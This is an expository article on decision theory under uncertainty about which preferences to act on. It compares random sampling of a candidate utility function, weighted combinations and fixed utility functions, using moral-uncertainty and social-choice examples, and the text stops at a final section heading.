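# Acting on a preference drawn at random: sampling, weighting and fixed utility functions

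## Preferences, utility functions and confidence in several of them

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose, given what it believes and what it wants. An agent is anything that can deliberate and act, usually a person. Most of the theory concerns an agent that is unsure about the world but clear about its own preferences. But many agents are unsure which preferences to act on. Someone may hesitate between two moral theories, a doctor may not know what an unconscious patient would want, and each member of a committee has their own preferences. Such an agent has some confidence in each of several preferences. It can settle on one, blend them all, or pick one at random and act on that. Social choice theorists, who study how groups turn their members' preferences into decisions, have found that picking at random has merits that are hard to get any other way.

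### Preference and utility

To prefer one option to another is to judge it more desirable, or more worth choosing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) sets out two conditions under which an agent's preferences form a ranking. Completeness requires that, for any two options, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them. Transitivity requires that an agent who likes Bangkok at least as much as Amsterdam, and Cardiff at least as much as Bangkok, also likes Cardiff at least as much as Amsterdam.

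If a preference over finitely many options meets both conditions, an ordinal utility function can represent it by assigning higher numbers to more preferred options. Only the order of the numbers matters, so 1, 2, 900 represents a ranking of three options as well as 1, 2, 3 does. Averages of ordinal utilities are therefore meaningless. Suppose one gamble leads with equal chances to outcomes numbered 2 and 4, and another to outcomes numbered 0 and 5. The averages are 3 and 2.5, so the first gamble looks better. But changing the 5 to 10 keeps the ranking of outcomes the same and raises the second gamble's average to 5, so the second gamble now looks better.

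An agent choosing between gambles needs numbers whose differences are meaningful. Frank Ramsey in 1926, and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in 1944, derived such numbers from preferences over lotteries, which are probability distributions over options. For example, a traveller might prefer Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam. We can offer the traveller a choice between a certain trip to Bangkok and a lottery that gives Cardiff with some probability and Amsterdam otherwise, then adjust the probability until the traveller is indifferent. If that happens when the probability of Cardiff is 3/4, Bangkok's value is three quarters of the way from Amsterdam's to Cardiff's, or 0.75 if Amsterdam is 0 and Cardiff is 1. Numbers of this kind form a cardinal utility function.

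The expected utility of a lottery *L* is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability:

$$EU(L) = \sum_k p_k \, u(O_k)$$

For the traveller's lottery this is 1/4 × 0 + 3/4 × 1 = 0.75, the same as for Bangkok, as it should be.

### The von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms

The traveller's example takes for granted that people should value a lottery at its expected utility. Von Neumann and Morgenstern did not take it for granted. They derived it from four conditions on an agent's preferences over lotteries:

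- Completeness: the agent can compare any two lotteries.
- Transitivity: its comparisons never run in a circle.
- Continuity: if the agent ranks three options as worst, middling and best, some lottery between the worst and the best is exactly as good to it as the middling one.
- Independence: if the agent likes one option at least as much as another, it still does when each is only a possible prize, at the same probability, and the remaining probability goes to the same third thing in both lotteries.

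A utility function assigns a number to each outcome. An agent meets all four conditions exactly when there is a utility function such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. The utility function is fixed if the agent never changes it and maximises its expected value in every choice.

All four axioms can be disputed. Transitivity has the most practical defence, known as the "money pump". Someone with circular preferences will pay a little to trade round the circle and end up with the same holding and less money. Continuity looks doubtful when the worst outcome is death and the best is a gain of ten dollars, although people do accept a small risk of death when they cross the street to pick up a ten-dollar bill.

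Many people violate Independence in a famous case from the economist Maurice Allais. One of a hundred tickets will be drawn. Most people prefer $2,400 for certain to a lottery that pays nothing on ticket 1, $2,500 on tickets 2 to 34 and $2,400 on the rest. When the payment on tickets 35 to 100 is removed from both options, many of the same people switch and prefer $2,500 on tickets 2 to 34 to $2,400 on tickets 1 to 34. Within each pair, the two options pay the same on tickets 35 to 100, so by Independence those tickets should make no difference, and no utility function fits both choices.

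In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) criticize completeness, objecting that utility functions leave no room for incommensurable values, which no common measure ranks against each other. Having one fixed utility function is therefore a demanding ideal even for an agent with no uncertainty.

### Why *u* and 2*u* are the same preference

The theorem does not pick out a unique set of numbers. Multiply every utility by a positive number *a* and add any number *b*, and the expected utility of each lottery becomes

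$$\sum_k p_k \, (a\,u(O_k) + b) = a\,EU(L) + b$$

Every lottery's score stretches and shifts in the same way, so their order stays the same and the agent makes the same choices. The traveller's utilities of 0, 0.75 and 1 could equally be 1, 4 and 5. With *a* = 2 and *b* = 0, *u* becomes 2*u*, which represents the same preference and does not describe an agent who cares twice as much. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on preferences, preference is the basic notion, and the utility function reflects it without being completely determined by it.

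The axioms do not supply a common scale for comparing the strength of different preferences. Suppose two travellers rank the three cities the same way and are both indifferent at 3/4, but for one the cities range from living hell to a dream come true, while for the other they range from quite bad to bad. Their utility functions can still be identical. Without a common scale, we cannot tell from their choices between lotteries whose gain from Amsterdam to Cardiff is larger.

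### The confidence distribution

A candidate preference is a ranking or utility function that the agent thinks it may be right to act on. The agent's confidence distribution assigns each candidate a weight between zero and one, and the weights sum to one. In *Moral Uncertainty*, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) use weights of this kind for an agent's confidence in rival moral theories. They do not suppose that anyone's confidence is really so precise, and they think their arguments would still hold with vaguer weights.

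A probability can measure how strongly someone believes something, or it can be an objective chance, like that of a fair coin landing heads. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* allows both readings within expected utility theory. An agent's confidence in each candidate utility function often starts as belief. If the agent then draws a candidate at random, weighted by its confidence, those beliefs set objective chances, so it has a 60% chance of acting on a candidate in which it has 60% confidence.

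Uncertainty about what to value is different from uncertainty about facts, though the two can look alike when written out. MacAskill and his co-authors show this with two cases about a doctor, Susan. In one, her patient has one of two equally likely conditions. Each condition has a drug that cures it completely but would kill a patient with the other, and a third drug almost cures both. Unless Susan can get a better diagnosis, which would end her difficulty, she should give the third drug, even though she knows that one of the other two would treat the patient better.

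In the other case, Susan has one vial of medicine and two dying patients, a human called Anne and a chimpanzee called Charlotte. The whole vial would bring Anne to a welfare of 50 or Charlotte to 100, and half each would bring both to 49. Susan knows all of this, but she does not know whether a chimpanzee's welfare counts for nothing or for as much as a human's, and no further test on either patient would settle that. She gives each view half her confidence. If Charlotte's welfare counts for nothing, treating Anne is worth 50, splitting the vial 49 and treating Charlotte 0. If it counts in full, the figures are 50, 98 and 100. Splitting is slightly wrong on both views, but MacAskill and colleagues think doing anything else would be morally reckless.

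Some philosophers deny that this second kind of uncertainty should affect what anyone does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* calls this position externalism and traces it to Brian Weatherson, Elizabeth Harman and Brian Hedden, among others. Weatherson objects that an agent who hedges between moral theories cares about rightness as such, when it should care about the people and things that matter. Harman argues that if moral beliefs settled what one ought to do, moral ignorance would be an excuse, and she holds that it is not.

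*Moral Uncertainty* gives a simple case against externalism. Jane would enjoy foie gras and risotto equally. She thinks animal welfare probably has no moral value but is not sure. The risotto is the better choice if animal welfare matters and no worse if it doesn't, so it is hard to believe that her doubt gives her no reason to order it. Externalism also doesn't cover every kind of uncertainty. What an unconscious patient would want is a fact about that patient, and an externalist can agree that a doctor should take ignorance of it into account.

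### Where the weights come from

Moral uncertainty is the source philosophers have studied most. In the seventeenth century, Jansenist theologians held that one must avoid any act with even a small probability of being wrong, while Jesuits allowed an act if the principle permitting it was at least as probable as the principle forbidding it. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord argue that most people should be less sure of their moral views than they are, because ethics is difficult, thoughtful people disagree about it, and people are generally overconfident. People who say they are 98% certain of something are wrong about 30% of the time. That evidence comes from questions with checkable answers, so extending it to ethics is a reasonable guess.

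In *Utilities as Random Variables*, Chajewska and Koller (2013) address a practical case of not knowing another person's preferences, the choice of a prenatal test. Both tests they consider raise the risk of miscarriage, but the riskier one is more accurate and available earlier, so the right choice depends heavily on what the patient cares about. The problem has 108 outcomes, or 66 after simplification, and interviewers elicited only about ten utilities an hour. Chajewska and Koller therefore treat the patient's utilities as random variables and learn their distribution from a database of other people's answers, rather than asking every patient about every outcome. They assume that the population falls into types whose members have similar utilities, so they can infer much about a patient's utilities from a few questions.

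In this case one utility function is correct, and the weights measure the agent's uncertainty about which one. *Maximum Utility Split Method for Utility Preference Elicitation (2026)* explicitly assumes that the person's true utility function stays the same throughout the questioning, and each answer shrinks the set of functions it might be.

A group also yields a confidence distribution, but its weights represent how much say each preference gets. If 60% of a club's members want one thing and 40% another, further questioning won't show that the minority's preference was false. The same database can provide weights for a group or for uncertainty about one person. Chajewska and Koller's figures describe both a population and how unsure a doctor should be about the next patient.

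The last source is a single person whose values change over a lifetime. A decision about a career or a child affects selves who will care about different things. In *Choosing for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew (2017) treats this as a problem of aggregating the selves' values, much as if they were members of a group. The weight a future self deserves then depends partly on what is fair to it, and not only on how likely the person is to become that self.

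### Three ways to act, and a proposal

An agent with confidence spread over several candidate utility functions can fix one of them and maximise its expected value in every choice. It can also use a weighted combination, scoring each option by the confidence-weighted sum of the candidates' utilities and choosing the option with the highest score. Or it can follow the sampling rule, drawing one candidate with probability equal to its confidence in that candidate and choosing the option that candidate ranks highest.

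A contributor to an online forum on rational agency has proposed defining an agent as a distribution over utility functions, with the usual single-function agent as a special case. The contributor hopes this wider model will fit a council, or a person whose selfish and unselfish parts do not combine into a single utility function. The model should obey one law, that the order in which one groups the members does not affect the result. For example, giving one member a third of the weight and splitting the rest equally between two others gives each a third, whichever two are paired first.

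The author warns that such a distribution does not yet determine how the agent decides. Averaging the utilities fails because *u* and 2*u* represent the same preference but can lead to different choices. Suppose two candidate utility functions have equal weight. One gives tea 1 and coffee 0, and the other gives tea 0 and coffee 1.5. Coffee has the higher average, 0.75 to 0.5. Doubling the first candidate's numbers leaves its preference unchanged, but tea then wins by 1 to 0.75. Another participant suggested reading the weights as relative power, with the members bargaining or fighting over the outcome, but acknowledged that predicting the result might take more information than the weights contain.

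### A running example

A common scale removes the difficulty over units and makes the other differences between the three ways of acting easier to see. Suppose an agent has three options, A, B and C, and two candidate preferences, P1 and P2, which rate the options from 0 to 100, with a point worth the same under both. C is a compromise that neither candidate ranks first but both rate highly. P1 rates C at 80, which means that someone with that preference would be indifferent between C for certain and a lottery with an 80% chance of A and a 20% chance of B.

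| Candidate preference | Confidence | Option A | Option B | Option C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | 60% | 100 | 0 | 80 |
| P2 | 40% | 0 | 100 | 80 |

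## Acting on one preference drawn at random

The sampling rule turns a confidence distribution and a menu of options into a choice in three steps:

1. For each candidate preference, find the option on the menu that it ranks best.
2. Draw one candidate, with probability equal to the agent's confidence in it.
3. Choose that candidate's best option.

The chance of an option is therefore the total confidence in the candidates that rank it first. Write *c*<sub>i</sub> for the confidence in candidate *P*<sub>i</sub>, and ρ(*x*, *D*) for the chance of choosing option *x* from menu *D*:

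$$\rho(x, D) = \sum_{i \,:\, P_i \text{ ranks } x \text{ best in } D} c_i$$

In the running example, P1 ranks A first and P2 ranks B first, so the agent chooses A 60% of the time, B 40% of the time and C never. Social choice theorists call the same rule random dictatorship when a voter is drawn instead of a candidate preference.

The rule uses only the top option in each ranking, so C has no chance of being chosen whether both candidates rate it 99 or both rate it 1. Doubling all of P1's numbers also changes nothing, so the rule needs no common scale. This removes the problem with tea and coffee, because an agent with equal confidence in the two preferences drinks each half the time, whichever numbers represent them.

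### Other ways of choosing unpredictably

Softmax choice is a common model of agents that choose unpredictably because they make mistakes. The agent has one utility function *u* and chooses each option with probability proportional to $e^{u/\tau}$, where a higher τ means more errors. Suppose its utilities are the confidence-weighted averages in the running example, which are 60 for A, 40 for B and 80 for C. With τ at 20, it chooses C, the compromise that sampling never picks, 67% of the time, A 24% and B 9%. Softmax treats the choices of A and B as errors, whereas every choice under the sampling rule is right for one candidate. Softmax also depends on the units of utility, so doubling the three averages with τ unchanged raises C's share to 87%.

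A mixed strategy in game theory is also a lottery over actions, but its purpose is to make a player unpredictable to an opponent. If a goalkeeper always dives left, kickers will shoot right, so a good goalkeeper dives each way just often enough that the kicker gains nothing by favouring a side. The probabilities come from the payoffs of the game, and in equilibrium the goalkeeper is indifferent between the two dives. A sampling agent needs no opponent, and its probabilities come from its confidence in P1 and P2, neither of which is indifferent between A and B.

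An agent could also always follow its most likely candidate instead of drawing one at random. If exactly one candidate is correct and the agent's confidence is accurate, this gives it a better chance of acting on the correct one. In the running example, that chance is 60%, compared with 0.6² + 0.4² = 52% for sampling. This is a disadvantage of sampling when the weights measure belief about a single correct preference, but it doesn't apply to a club whose members want different things.

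Following the most likely candidate also has a serious problem. *Resolving moral uncertainty with randomization*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes an agent with 60% confidence in utilitarianism and 40% in Kantianism. The agent then notices that utilitarianism has two versions, one about pleasure and one about satisfying preferences, and gives each 30%. Kantianism is now the most likely theory, so the agent follows it, even though its confidence in Kantianism hasn't changed. Under the sampling rule, the split makes no difference where the two versions agree, because their chances still add up to 60%.

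### The sortition model and the problem of ties

The post calls sampling among moral theories the sortition model, after the practice of filling offices by lot. An agent with 20% confidence in Kantianism, 30% in virtue ethics and 50% in utilitarianism follows each theory in the same percentage of cases.

The model is appealing largely because it needs no common scale and limits the influence of extreme theories. Suppose an agent has 1% confidence in a version of Christianity that promises infinite happiness. In a weighted sum, that theory outweighs any finite good the other theories recognise, while under sampling it decides 1% of cases.

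But the model is flawed because it can lead an agent to do something no theory recommends. In the post's example, Theory 1 permits both punching someone and not punching them, while all the other theories forbid punching. Not punching is at least as good on every theory and better on most, so the agent should obviously not punch. The post calls this principle moral dominance. Yet if the agent draws Theory 1, the two options tie and the sampling rule doesn't settle the choice. An agent with 10% confidence in Theory 1 that breaks ties with a coin flip would punch someone 5% of the time.

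The agent can choose a dominated option only when the drawn theory has a tie for best option. If the theory ranks one option strictly above the rest, every other option is worse on that theory, so none can dominate the one the agent chooses. A suitable rule for breaking ties is therefore enough to restore dominance.

The simplest such rule is to draw again. The agent keeps the options that tie for first on the drawn theory, draws another theory, keeps the best of those options on that theory, and repeats this until one option remains or every theory ranks the remaining options equally. If the agent draws Theory 1 first, it keeps drawing until it reaches a theory that forbids punching. The rule never selects a dominated option, because whenever such an option survives a draw, the option that dominates it survives too, so the dominated option can never be the only one left. The version with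 voters in place of theories is called random serial dictatorship.

Redrawing also deals with nihilism, the view that no act is better than any other. According to the post, any confidence in nihilism leaves a weighted sum undefined. Redrawing instead divides nihilism's share among the other theories in proportion to their own shares. If an agent gives 20% to nihilism, 50% to Kantianism and 30% to utilitarianism, and the last two disagree, it follows Kantianism 62.5% of the time (50/80). This seems fair to nihilism. It is less clearly fair to a theory that is indifferent about this choice but not about others, because bargaining before the draw could have exchanged that theory's share for influence over those other choices.

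Near-ties are still a problem. Suppose punching scores 0.0002 and not punching 0.0001 under Theory 1, while they score 0 and 1,000 under every other theory. An agent that draws Theory 1 will punch, because punching scores slightly higher. The force of this example depends on the theories sharing a common scale. Without one, Theory 1's scores could just as well be 2,000,000 and 1,000,000. One possible fix, discussed in the post, is to give the agent a random chance of switching to another theory, with odds that depend on how strongly the other theories favour a different option. But that would require the same comparison of strengths that made weighted sums difficult.

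### Runoff rounds

Many moral theories forbid some acts outright and are neutral about others, and a single draw makes little use of this. The post therefore proposes three rounds, with a new draw in each. In its example, the theories assess four options as follows:

| Option | Theory 1 | Theory 2 | Theory 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 10 | 11 |
| B | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| C | 10 | neutral | 13 |
| D | forbidden | 10 | −10, forbidden |

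Suppose the agent draws Theory 1, then Theory 2, then Theory 3. In the first round it removes whatever the drawn theory forbids, and Theory 1 forbids D. In the second it removes whatever the drawn theory is neutral about, and Theory 2 is neutral about C. In the last it takes the remaining option that the drawn theory ranks highest. Theory 3 ranks C highest overall, but C has been removed, so the agent takes A. If a theory would remove every remaining option, the agent draws another theory instead.

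A stricter version would remove every option that any theory forbids. According to the post, this is too harsh, because with hundreds of theories under consideration, a single theory could eliminate every option except the one it slightly prefers.

Even in the milder version, a theory's influence isn't proportional to the agent's confidence in it. In the near-tie, Theory 1 slightly favours punching and the other theories forbid it, so punching can win only if the agent draws Theory 1 in both the first round and the last. With 60% confidence in Theory 1, the agent would punch at most 36% of the time, and with 1% confidence at most once in 10,000. Most people will welcome that result for punching, but they may like it less when they find the forbidding theory absurd. Runoffs also need more information than a utility function contains. A low number doesn't show whether an act is forbidden, since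 an act rated −1 may be the best one available.

### A random point between the theories

The post's other proposal, convex randomization, mixes the theories before choosing. It plots each theory as a point on a graph with one axis for each option. Suppose Theory 1 rates A at 1 and B at 6, Theory 2 rates them 5 and 4, and Theory 3 rates them 1 and 2. The points (1, 6), (5, 4) and (1, 2) form a triangle, which is their convex hull, the shape a tight rubber band would make around them. The agent picks a random point inside the triangle and treats its coordinates as the scores of A and B. If the point is (2, 3), for example, the agent chooses B.

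A is the best option only in a corner near Theory 2 that makes up one twelfth of the triangle, so the agent chooses A about 8% of the time. Plain sampling with equal confidence in the three theories would choose A 33% of the time. The figures differ because sampling from the hull takes account of how strongly each theory favours an option, and Theory 2 favours A by one point while Theory 1 favours B by five.

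A dominated option, one that is worse than another on at least one theory and better on none, can't win. Every point inside the triangle is a weighted average that gives every theory some weight, so the dominated option always scores lower. Splitting theories isn't a problem either, because adding a near-copy of an existing theory barely changes the shape.

These gains come with drawbacks. The method needs a common scale, and a theory that assigns enormous values can stretch the hull until the option it ranks highest nearly always wins. The method also ignores how confident the agent is in each theory. The post presents this as an advantage, since some people would rather not assign probabilities to moral theories, but it has odd results. A fourth theory that rates A at 2 and B at 4 lies inside the triangle, so adding it changes nothing, even if the agent is 90% confident in it.

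The hull has an interior only if there are more theories than options. The running example has two theories and three options, so its hull is a line segment. If the agent picks a point on that segment uniformly at random, A scores 100*t*, B scores 100(1 − *t*) and C scores 80, with *t* distributed uniformly between 0 and 1. A wins when *t* is above 0.8, B wins when it is below 0.2, and C wins the remaining 60% of the time. A and B each have a 20% chance of winning, even though the agent is more confident in P1.

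Random choice also makes an agent look inconsistent, and so harder to coordinate with. For agents who mind this, the post suggests using the hull's centre of gravity instead of a random point. In the running example, that is the middle of the line, where A and B score 50 and C scores 80, so the agent always chooses C. This replaces sampling with a weighted combination whose weights come from the hull's geometry.

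### What an observer can learn

Economists and psychologists often have only records of how often each option is chosen from each menu. A random utility model explains these records by assuming that each choice follows a ranking newly drawn from a probability distribution. A sampling agent follows this same rule when it makes a fresh draw for each choice. Lin (2026) points out in *On the (Non-)Uniqueness of Random Non-Expected Utility* that the distribution can describe one person whose preferences vary or a population whose members differ.

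In 1995, Loomes and Sugden proposed a theory in which an individual acts on one preference drawn at random. Braga's *Is Preference Reversal Just Stochastic Variation?* applies it to people who choose one bet over another but put a higher price on the bet they turned down. Some distributions over preferences predict this pattern, so this apparent inconsistency need not come from inconsistent preferences.

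In a random utility model, adding an option to a menu never raises the chance of choosing an option already on it. This testable property, called regularity, holds because any candidate that ranks an existing option best on the longer menu also ranks it best on the shorter one. Suppose a diner orders chicken 60% of the time and fish 40%, but orders the same chicken dish 70% of the time once the restaurant adds an overpriced version of it. No fixed confidence distribution can produce those figures.

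Softmax choice also passes the test, because a new option takes some probability from all the others. Regularity therefore can't distinguish a sampling agent from an error-prone one. But some agents who randomise on purpose violate it. *Deliberately Stochastic* (2018) models people who choose the lottery they like best over the options on the menu, and shows that when they randomise because the options complement each other, they must violate regularity. For instance, a traveller might prefer a coin toss between the beach and the mountains to a city trip, but prefer the city to either one for certain. Offered the beach or the city, this traveller always takes the city. Adding the mountains to the menu raises the chance of the beach from zero to a half.

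An observer may also see circular choices, even if every candidate ranking is transitive. Suppose an agent has equal confidence in three rankings: A over B over C, B over C over A, and C over A over B. If it makes a new draw for each choice between two options, it picks A over B, B over C and C over A with probability 2/3 each. All three happen together with probability 8/27, and the reverse circle has probability 1/27, so the agent's choices are circular a third of the time. No other confidence distribution over rankings of three options gives a higher probability of circular choices. If the agent used a single draw for all three choices, they would never be circular.

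For menus drawn from four or more options, regularity is not a complete test. Block and Marschak (1959), in *Random Orderings and Stochastic Theories of Response*, studied random rankings of this kind, and the complete test uses quantities that carry their names, the Block-Marschak polynomials. For an option *x* on menu *D*, take the chance of *x* from *D*, subtract its chances from the menus with one extra option, add its chances from those with two extra, and so on:

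$$K(x, D) = \sum_{E \supseteq D} (-1)^{|E| - |D|} \, \rho(x, E)$$

For a sampling agent, *K* is the total confidence in candidates that rank *x* above everything else on *D* and below everything not on *D*. Confidence can't be negative, so neither can *K*. *Frame-dependent Random Utility* (2025) credits this result to Block and Marschak, and the harder converse to Falmagne in 1978, which is that if no *K* is negative, some distribution over rankings produces the observed choices.

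In the running example, an observer who doesn't know either candidate ranking can use these sums to work out both rankings and their weights. Offered only B and C, the agent takes C 60% of the time, because P1 prefers it to B. From the full menu it never takes C, so *K*(C, {B, C}) is 0.6 − 0 = 0.6. This is the confidence in the ranking A over C over B, which is P1. The same calculation for A and C gives 0.4 for B over C over A, which is P2.

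With four options, an agent's choices may not be enough to determine its confidence in each ranking. Suppose one agent has equal confidence in the rankings ABCD and BADC, and another has equal confidence in ABDC and BACD. Both agents choose any given option from any given menu with the same frequency. An observer could tell that each agent ranks A above B half the time and C above D half the time, but not whether it does both in the same ranking. Lin credits Fishburn (1998) with the general point that different distributions can produce the same choices.

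### When the options are lotteries

The ambiguity disappears if the options are lotteries and every candidate is a von Neumann-Morgenstern utility function. Gul and Pesendorfer (2006), in *Random Expected Utility*, showed that an agent's choice frequencies fit a model of this kind exactly when they meet four conditions:

- Monotonicity: adding lotteries to a menu never raises the chance of one already there. This is regularity again.
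- Linearity: if every lottery on the menu is mixed with the same other lottery in the same proportion, the choice probabilities stay the same. This is the Independence axiom for random choice.
- Extremeness: the agent never chooses a lottery that is only a mixture of others on the menu. A coin toss between A and B can't be strictly better than both for an agent that maximises expected utility.
- Mixture continuity: choice probabilities change smoothly, without jumps, as the proportions in a mixture of menus change.

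An observer can use lotteries to learn how strongly a candidate favours one option over another, as well as which option it favours. Suppose the agent in the running example must choose between C and a lottery that gives A with probability *p* and B otherwise. P1 favours the lottery only when *p* is above 0.8, and P2 only when *p* is below 0.2. The agent therefore takes the lottery 40% of the time when *p* is below 0.2, never when *p* is between 0.2 and 0.8, and 60% of the time when *p* is above 0.8. The observer can infer how highly each candidate rates C from the values of *p* where the frequency changes, and the agent's confidence in each candidate from the sizes of the changes.

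Lin gives a short proof that this works in general for lotteries over money. Lin sets the utility of the smallest prize to 0 and of the largest to 1, then compares a lottery that gives every prize some chance with slightly altered versions of it. One can work out the distribution of a weighted sum of the unknown utilities from how often the agent keeps the original lottery, and different alterations give different sums. The distributions of all these sums together determine the distribution over utility functions, by the Cramér-Wold theorem.

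The *Supplement to "Random Expected Utility"* (2006) uses a second randomly drawn utility function to break ties between lotteries under the first, much as redrawing does for moral theories. Lin instead assumes that the observer sees the full set of best options, so no tie needs breaking.

Allais's tickets showed that expected utility does not describe everyone, and Lin asks how far the result extends to other models. It still holds for disappointment aversion, a model that adds one number to expected utility for how differently a person treats prizes above and below a lottery's overall value. It also holds for weighted expected utility, in which each prize has a weight as well as a utility, but only with three prizes. With four or more, different distributions can again produce the same choices. Lin leaves open why the result holds for only some models.

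Even where the result holds, a sampling agent's choices can reveal its whole confidence distribution without revealing a common scale.

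## Combining the candidates into one weighted utility function

The sampling rule looks only at each candidate's favourite option. A weighted combination uses all of a candidate's numbers. It scores each option *x* by the sum of the candidates' utilities *u*<sub>i</sub>, weighted by confidence:

$$V(x) = \sum_i c_i \, u_i(x)$$

In the running example, C scores 80, A scores 60 and B scores 40, so the agent always chooses C, the compromise option that a sampling agent never chooses.

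When the candidates are moral theories, philosophers call this maximising expected choiceworthiness, where an option's choiceworthiness is the strength of the reasons for choosing it. MacAskill and colleagues defend it as the default method, mainly because it treats moral uncertainty the same way as factual uncertainty. Suppose Sophie is sure that she shouldn't eat any animal that is a person, but not sure whether chickens are persons. She can't tell whether she is unsure about what chickens experience, which is a factual question, or about what makes something a person, which is a moral one. If the two kinds of uncertainty called for different methods, Sophie might have to work out which kind she had before deciding whether to eat chicken, which seems absurd.

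We can assign probabilities to moral theories even if, as one objection holds, moral truths are necessary. Mathematical truths are necessary too, yet someone who hasn't worked out the thousandth digit of π should value a bet that pays $1 if the digit is 7 at about ten cents.

### The same choices as a fixed utility function

If the candidates share a common scale and the agent's confidence doesn't change, a weighted combination is just a fixed utility function. For a lottery *L* that gives outcome *O*<sub>k</sub> with probability *p*<sub>k</sub>:

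$$\sum_i c_i \, EU_i(L) = \sum_i c_i \sum_k p_k \, u_i(O_k)$$

$$= \sum_k p_k \sum_i c_i \, u_i(O_k) = \sum_k p_k \, \bar{u}(O_k)$$

Here *ū* is the confidence-weighted mean of the candidates' utilities. The agent therefore makes the same choices as one that has no doubts and values A at 60, B at 40 and C at 80, so an observer could not infer P1 and P2 from any record of its choices.

The two agents respond differently to new evidence. If it raises the first agent's confidence in P1 above 80%, that agent switches to A, while the agent with the fixed utility function still chooses C. They also differ over whether to seek such evidence. If the first agent could find out which candidate is correct before choosing, it would always get an option worth 100 instead of 80, so it would give up as much as 20 points for the answer. The second agent would give up nothing, because it would choose C whatever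 the answer was.

### Confidence that depends on the action

*Accounting for Context* (Szabo and Modgil, 2025) goes further by letting confidence in each moral theory depend on which action the agent is assessing. In its example, a small firefighting robot can save only one of two hospital rooms. The left room holds insulin made scarce by a blockade, and the right room holds an unconscious patient. Act utilitarianism, which judges each action by its consequences, gives the left room a score of 1 and the right room 0. Two-level utilitarianism, which follows rules where it has them and calculates consequences elsewhere, gives them 4 and 3. The robot begins with 60% confidence in act utilitarianism and 40% in the two-level theory.

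The robot can't predict consequences well because its computer is too weak. For each room, it cuts its confidence in any theory whose score relies on a prediction to a tenth, then rescales the weights to sum to one. Both theories rely on predictions for the left room, so the weights stay at 60% and 40% and the room scores 2.2. For the right room, the two-level theory has a simple rule about saving lives, so its weight rises from 40% to 87% and the room scores 2.61. The robot goes right, although both theories rank the left room higher.

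This violates the Pareto condition. Szabo and Modgil prove that weighted sums can always violate it if the adjustments are flexible enough, and they don't think this is a problem. They compare it to Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds within every group reverses when the groups are combined. At Berkeley, women had higher admission rates than men within departments but a lower rate overall, because more of them applied to departments that were hard to get into.

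The robot's choice is still hard to defend. If it uses the same weights for both rooms, the left room scores exactly one point higher, whatever the weights are. The right room scores higher only because the robot uses different weights to average each room's scores. A robot that distrusts its forecast about the insulin could instead lower its factual estimate of how much good the insulin would do, and keep the same confidence in each theory for both rooms.

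### Harsanyi's theorem

Sophie's example doesn't help a club whose members want different things, because its weights don't measure belief. The economist John Harsanyi gave a different argument for weighted sums in 1955, which was originally about a society and its members. With candidate preferences in place of the members, it has three premises:

- Each candidate's preferences over lotteries meet the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms, so a utility function *u*<sub>i</sub> represents them.
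- The agent's own overall preferences over the same lotteries also meet the axioms, so a utility function *U* represents them.
- If every candidate is indifferent between two lotteries, so is the agent.

The theorem concludes that *U* is a weighted sum of the candidates' utilities, plus a constant:

$$U = \sum_i a_i \, u_i + b$$

The third premise implies that the agent's expected utility for a lottery depends only on the candidates' expected utilities for it. Each candidate's expected utility for a mixture of two lotteries is the average of its expected utilities for the two, weighted by their proportions in the mixture. By the second premise, the same is true of the agent's expected utility. The agent's expected utility must therefore be a weighted sum of the candidates' expected utilities, plus a constant, because no other function of them preserves these averages.

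These premises allow a weight to be zero or negative. To make all the weights positive, we can add the premise that the agent prefers one lottery to another whenever at least one candidate ranks it higher and none ranks it lower.

The theorem shows that some weights exist, but it doesn't determine them or the scale, and it doesn't show that the weights equal the agent's confidence. In the running example, an agent with weights of 0.9 and 0.1 chooses A and an agent with weights of 0.6 and 0.4 chooses C, yet both satisfy every premise. The weights also depend on the units. If we multiply P2's utilities by ten and divide its weight by ten, *U* stays the same.

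A sampling agent rejects the second premise. An agent that maximises a single *U* could sometimes choose A and sometimes B only if the two tied for best. In the running example, A and B tie only if the two candidates have equal weight, but then C scores 80 while A and B score 50 each.

### Ten times the numbers, the same preference

Without a common scale, the running example has the same problem as tea and coffee. If we multiply P2's numbers by ten, the scores become 60 for A, 400 for B and 368 for C, so B now wins. If we multiply P1's numbers by ten instead, A wins.

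Even closely related moral theories can be hard to put on one scale. Utilitarianism values every extra year of good life equally, while prioritarianism gives more weight to benefits for people who are worse off. On both theories, saving two similar people is twice as good as saving one. But MacAskill and colleagues show that giving one life saved the same value on both doesn't match their units, because the exchange rate depends on whose life is saved. Suppose a drug gives each patient nine more years, and prioritarianism values a life at the square root of its length. For a patient aged 16, the gain is 9 utilitarian units and √25 − √16 = 1 prioritarian unit, an exchange rate of 9 to 1. For a patient aged 64, the gain is again 9 utilitarian units but only about 0.54 prioritarian units, a rate of almost 17 to 1.

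A rough scale may be enough, though. In the running example, C wins as long as a point under P2 is worth between 0.375 and 6 points under P1. Pivato (2009), in *Social choice with approximate interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, argues that people can make crude comparisons of this kind even if precise ones are impossible. Someone whose family is healthy and safe is clearly better off than someone whose family is suffering in a concentration camp. People also compare their present lives with those of their past and future selves, whose personalities may be quite different. Pivato proves that even weak comparisons can rule out most of the options that the Pareto condition leaves open.

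If the agent averages over possible exchange rates, its choice can depend on whether it counts in P1 points or P2 points. Suppose a P2 point is equally likely to be worth 1 or 12 P1 points. The average is 6.5, so B wins. In P2 points, the same uncertainty means that a P1 point is equally likely to be worth 1 or 1/12 of a P2 point. The average is then about 0.54, and C wins comfortably.

### Tiny confidence and enormous stakes

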